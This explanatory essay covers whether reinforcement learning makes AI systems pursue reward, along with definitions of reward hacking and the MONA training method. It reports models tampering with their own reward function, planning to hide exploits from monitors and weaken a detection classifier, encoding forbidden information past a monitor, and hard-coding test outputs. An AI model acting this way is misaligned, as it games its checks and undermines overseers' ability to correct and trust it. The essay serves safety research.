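An influential argument from 2022 denies that reinforcement learning produces such systems by default. It concerns policy gradient methods such as PPO and has four premises:

1. Reward affects the agent only by changing its parameters. The return sets the size and direction of an update, but the policy doesn't have to represent reward at all.
2. An update strengthens the computations that led to the action. When the robot shelves a parcel, these are mostly about parcels, shelves and its own arm.
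3. Training can strengthen a computation such as "do whatever triggers the scanner" only if it already occurs and affects the robot's actions. Early in training, it probably doesn't.
4. By the time the robot understands the scanner well enough to exploit it, it already pursues shelved parcels. It can foresee that collecting empty scans would train it to stop shelving, which gives it a reason not to start.

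If the premises hold, reward is usually not a trained system's main goal. The argument also concludes that a reward function is a schedule of updates, not a measure of how good each outcome is. This second conclusion is too strong for small problems, where an algorithm can find the policy with the highest expected return J, and the reward function determines which policy that is.

If an agent keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning with a table is proven to reach the policy with the highest expected return, even if that policy involves tricking the scanner. No robot in a real warehouse explores this thoroughly, so the convergence theorems are weaker evidence against the argument than they seem.

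Another objection is that training selects for high return and should therefore select for systems that have return as their goal. But if the scanner works perfectly during training, a robot that pursues scans and one that pursues shelved parcels get the same return, so training can't favour either. Suppose instead that in one episode in 50 the scanner accepts passes without a parcel, and a robot that pursues scans can use this to get a return of 10 instead of 1. That robot then averages 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, while the robot that pursues shelved parcels averages 1. Training now favours pursuing scans, provided the robot discovers the fault before training ends.

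### Replies to the argument

Part of the dispute is about words. Expected return can be the training algorithm's objective regardless of what the trained policy pursues, and some critics say they made this distinction before 2022. The argument doesn't cover programs that search for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, because they are designed to pursue reward.

*Reward Function Design* discusses systems that judge plans by a learned value function. Its example is people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they judge it bad by their learned values, although taking it would be rewarding. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone to change what they find rewarding. This example fits the fourth premise. But further training tends to bring the learned values closer to the reward function, including its errors. If the reward function penalises only detected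 thefts, the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of theft.

The second and third premises are weaker for language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, these models have already been trained on text about rewards, graders and training, so a computation about what the grader will accept can occur on the first task. Training may also strengthen this computation more often than it strengthens a method for solving integrals, because the computation is useful on every task and the method helps only with integrals. Partly for this reason, the argument's author now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

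The evidence doesn't settle whether trained models pursue reward as a goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, reports signs of motivations like reward-seeking in some current models. But a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or imitating what it has read about AI. It may also pursue reward as a means to some other end. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, language models that had learned to exploit simpler flaws altered their own reward function in very rare cases.

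### Reward over the episode, return on the action, or deployment

Redwood Research argues that if training can produce a system that pursues reward, it can also produce systems with similar aims. An action leads to reward, the return from that action determines the update, and the update affects how the system behaves once it is in use. A system could pursue any of these:

- reward over the whole episode
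- the return credited to its current action
- influence on what the deployed system does, even at the cost of reward

Redwood Research calls all of these fitness-seekers. It contrasts them with schemers, which seek influence to achieve something else later. It argues that fitness-seekers are plausible because each has one simple goal that works in every training task, and they don't need the schemer's extra reasoning about why to cooperate with training. These are conjectures about idealised types, and Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixed motives.

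The first two aims lead to the same behaviour in most language-model training. With a single score at the end and γ = 1, the return from every action equals that score, so the same action is best for both aims. The aims can also agree when there are several rewards. With ordinary discounting, the episode's total is a fixed amount from the past plus γᵗG_t, so whatever maximises G_t also maximises the total.

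Pursuing reward over the episode differs from pursuing the return credited to the current action when the training program credits an action with something other than the total reward from that action to the end of the episode. Suppose a task has two steps, and each action is credited only with its own score. At the first step, a plain draft scores 0.8 and leads to a score of 0.5 at the second. A misleading draft scores 0.6 and leads to a score of 1. A system that pursues reward over the episode writes the misleading draft, which brings a total of 1.6 rather than 1.3, while a system that pursues the return credited to its current action writes the plain draft, which scores 0.8 rather than 0.6 at that step.

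Clipping can also make training favour a system that doesn't pursue expected return. PPO limits how much one update can change an action's probability, so beyond some point a higher return has no further effect. If returns above 1 count only as 1, a gamble with a 10% chance of returning 20, and otherwise 0, has an expected return of 2 but an average effect on the update of only 0.1, less than that of a certain return of 1. Training would therefore favour a system that took the certain return over one that pursued expected return and took the gamble.

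Redwood Research suggests an "honest test" to detect a system that pursues reward over the episode. Developers truthfully offer the system control of its own weights and training in an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about the current episode should accept, even if the developers will then withdraw it from use, while one that wants to be deployed should decline. The test works only if the system believes the offer, and training against the test could teach it not to believe such offers. Developers who keep removing the systems that accept may end up with one that pursues deployment and is harder to detect.

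The length of an episode also affects how much opportunity a system has to gain control of its reward. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so a model's later report on its own mistakes is a separate episode if it earns a separate reward. A system that treats its whole deployment as one episode has far more opportunity than one scored after a single short task.

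### Whether reward-seeking would extend beyond the episode

A system might also pursue reward in later episodes, or reward for every copy with the same weights. Language models may be inclined to include other copies because they are trained on text that refers to all copies of a model by one name, and because developers often train them to have a consistent character. If training episodes never affect each other, a goal that includes other episodes doesn't reduce the reward a system receives, so training doesn't remove it.

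A model that seeks reward beyond the current episode can lose reward when episodes interact. Suppose a model exploits a faulty grader and can then earn reward in a separate episode by honestly reporting what it did. If it hides the exploit so that later copies can use it, it loses that reward. Training could then narrow the model's aim to the current episode, or it could teach the model to hide its wider aim until training is over, which would be much worse for its developers.

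There is little evidence on which of these would happen. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to exploit graders, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that detects such behaviour. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier, although this wouldn't affect its current reward. That suggests the model had an aim beyond the episode, but the researchers had built it to misbehave.

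### Reward hacking defined by expected return

Reports of "reward hacking" often come up in this debate, but the formal definition concerns reward functions and doesn't mention motives. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward function with a proxy, the one that training uses. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

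J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Switching from π to π′ then improves the policy under the proxy reward but makes it worse under the true reward. The definition applies to a particular environment and set of policies.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a reward of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because the proxy never ranks a worse set above a better one.

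If random choices are allowed, the second proxy becomes hackable too. Cleaning the attic half the time has an expected return of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen has an expected return of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same J. The proof relies on J being linear in the occupancy measure. A small change of policy moves the occupancy measure in some direction, and each J rises or falls depending on how well that direction matches its rewards. If the two values of J increase fastest in different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

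In the running example with γ = 0.9 and equally likely starts, suppose the proxy records the prize as 9 instead of 10.

| Policy | J by the proxy | True J |
|---|---|---|
| Always take | 4 | 4 |
| Wait with probability 0.6 in Near and 0.4 in Far | 3.90 | 4.11 |
| Wait in Near, take in Far | 4.92 | 5.24 |

Changing from the second policy to the first raises the proxy's J and lowers the true J, so the pair is hackable. The third policy is still best by both measures, so an agent that fully maximised the proxy would do what the designer wants. The two reward functions also rank the four deterministic policies identically, so the pair would not be hackable if the agent could use only those. When the set of policies is finite, there are generally proxies that are unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward, such as the one that ignored the kitchen.

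The theorem still holds when only policies with nearly the highest proxy J are considered, because small changes in every direction are still possible among them. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a pair as hackable even if training would never find any of the misranked policies, and they stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They still advise developers to test any policy trained on a learned reward function before using it.

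*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition based on the policy that training leads to. The proxy must first be reasonable, meaning that its rewards correlate with the true rewards in the states and actions that a reference policy visits. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true J than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses this definition and describes it as less strict than the 2022 definition. The proxy with a prize of 9 is not hackable in this sense, because maximising it gives the best policy.

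Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the reference policy. An agent trained on the faulty sensor, which reports a reward of 40 for taking instead of 4, always takes and has a true J of 4. If the reference policy waits in Near and takes in Far, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.4, and the agent's true J is lower than the reference policy's 5.24, so the proxy is hackable. If the reference policy waits half the time in both states, its true J is 3.82, which is lower than the agent's, so the same proxy is not hackable.

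Most people use the phrase more loosely, and *Reward Function Design* notes that its meaning has recently drifted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any agent that gets a high reward in a way its designer would not want if they understood it. A typical case is a model that writes the expected test outputs into its program instead of solving the problem. The model has exploited its grader, but this isn't evidence that it wants reward, because it may be following a habit that training strengthened.

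### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) to prevent exploits that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor to gain reward later. An overseer may not recognise such a plan, so penalising it isn't enough. MONA instead removes the training incentive for the early steps.

Instead of maximising the return, MONA chooses the action that maximises

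r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

In the running example, an overseer who knows that Near-1 is worth 7.2 gives waiting an approval of 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48. Taking gets only 4, so the agent waits in Near. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ideal approval of this kind always leads to an optimal policy. But if the overseer thinks Near-1 is worth only 3, waiting gets 2.7, so the agent takes and earns 2.48 less on average than it would under the best policy.

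One of their experiments uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole gives a reward of 1, and every step gives a reward of −0.01. The episode is meant to end after one box, but it ends only if the camera detects the box going in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in both. If the intended solution takes 5 steps and the exploit takes 15, their returns are 0.95 and 1.85, so ordinary training favours the exploit.

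*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original team's released data and adds a pilot in which a trained classifier supplies the approval.

| Training | Exploit | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath read the first two rows from the original data, so they are not an independent replication. The third row is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has hardly learned anything, including the exploit. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the low success rate to too little training.

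Farquhar and colleagues also tested a language model on loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but with ordinary training the model learned to hide it in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than a Welsh applicant. Its score rose above what was possible without using nationality, and fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The swap made no difference to the model trained with MONA.

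The protection depended on how the overseer formed its approval. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the trained model learned to word its output in ways that influenced the copy, and the exploit returned. If approval depends entirely on the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. They therefore don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think monitoring and correcting exploits is usually enough. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as writing the expected test outputs into a program, and the agent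 still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

Removing an incentive from training also doesn't determine what the trained system pursues. Redwood Research suggests that MONA favours systems that pursue the return on each action over ones that pursue reward across the episode, though it may produce neither. Developers could drop the approval term when they deploy a system that pursues the return on each action, so that every action's return again equals the final score. The system would do ordinary tasks just as well, and a single action would give it little room to seize control of its reward. Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, because the system might still cooperate across separate actions if the one that gained control could easily reward the others.
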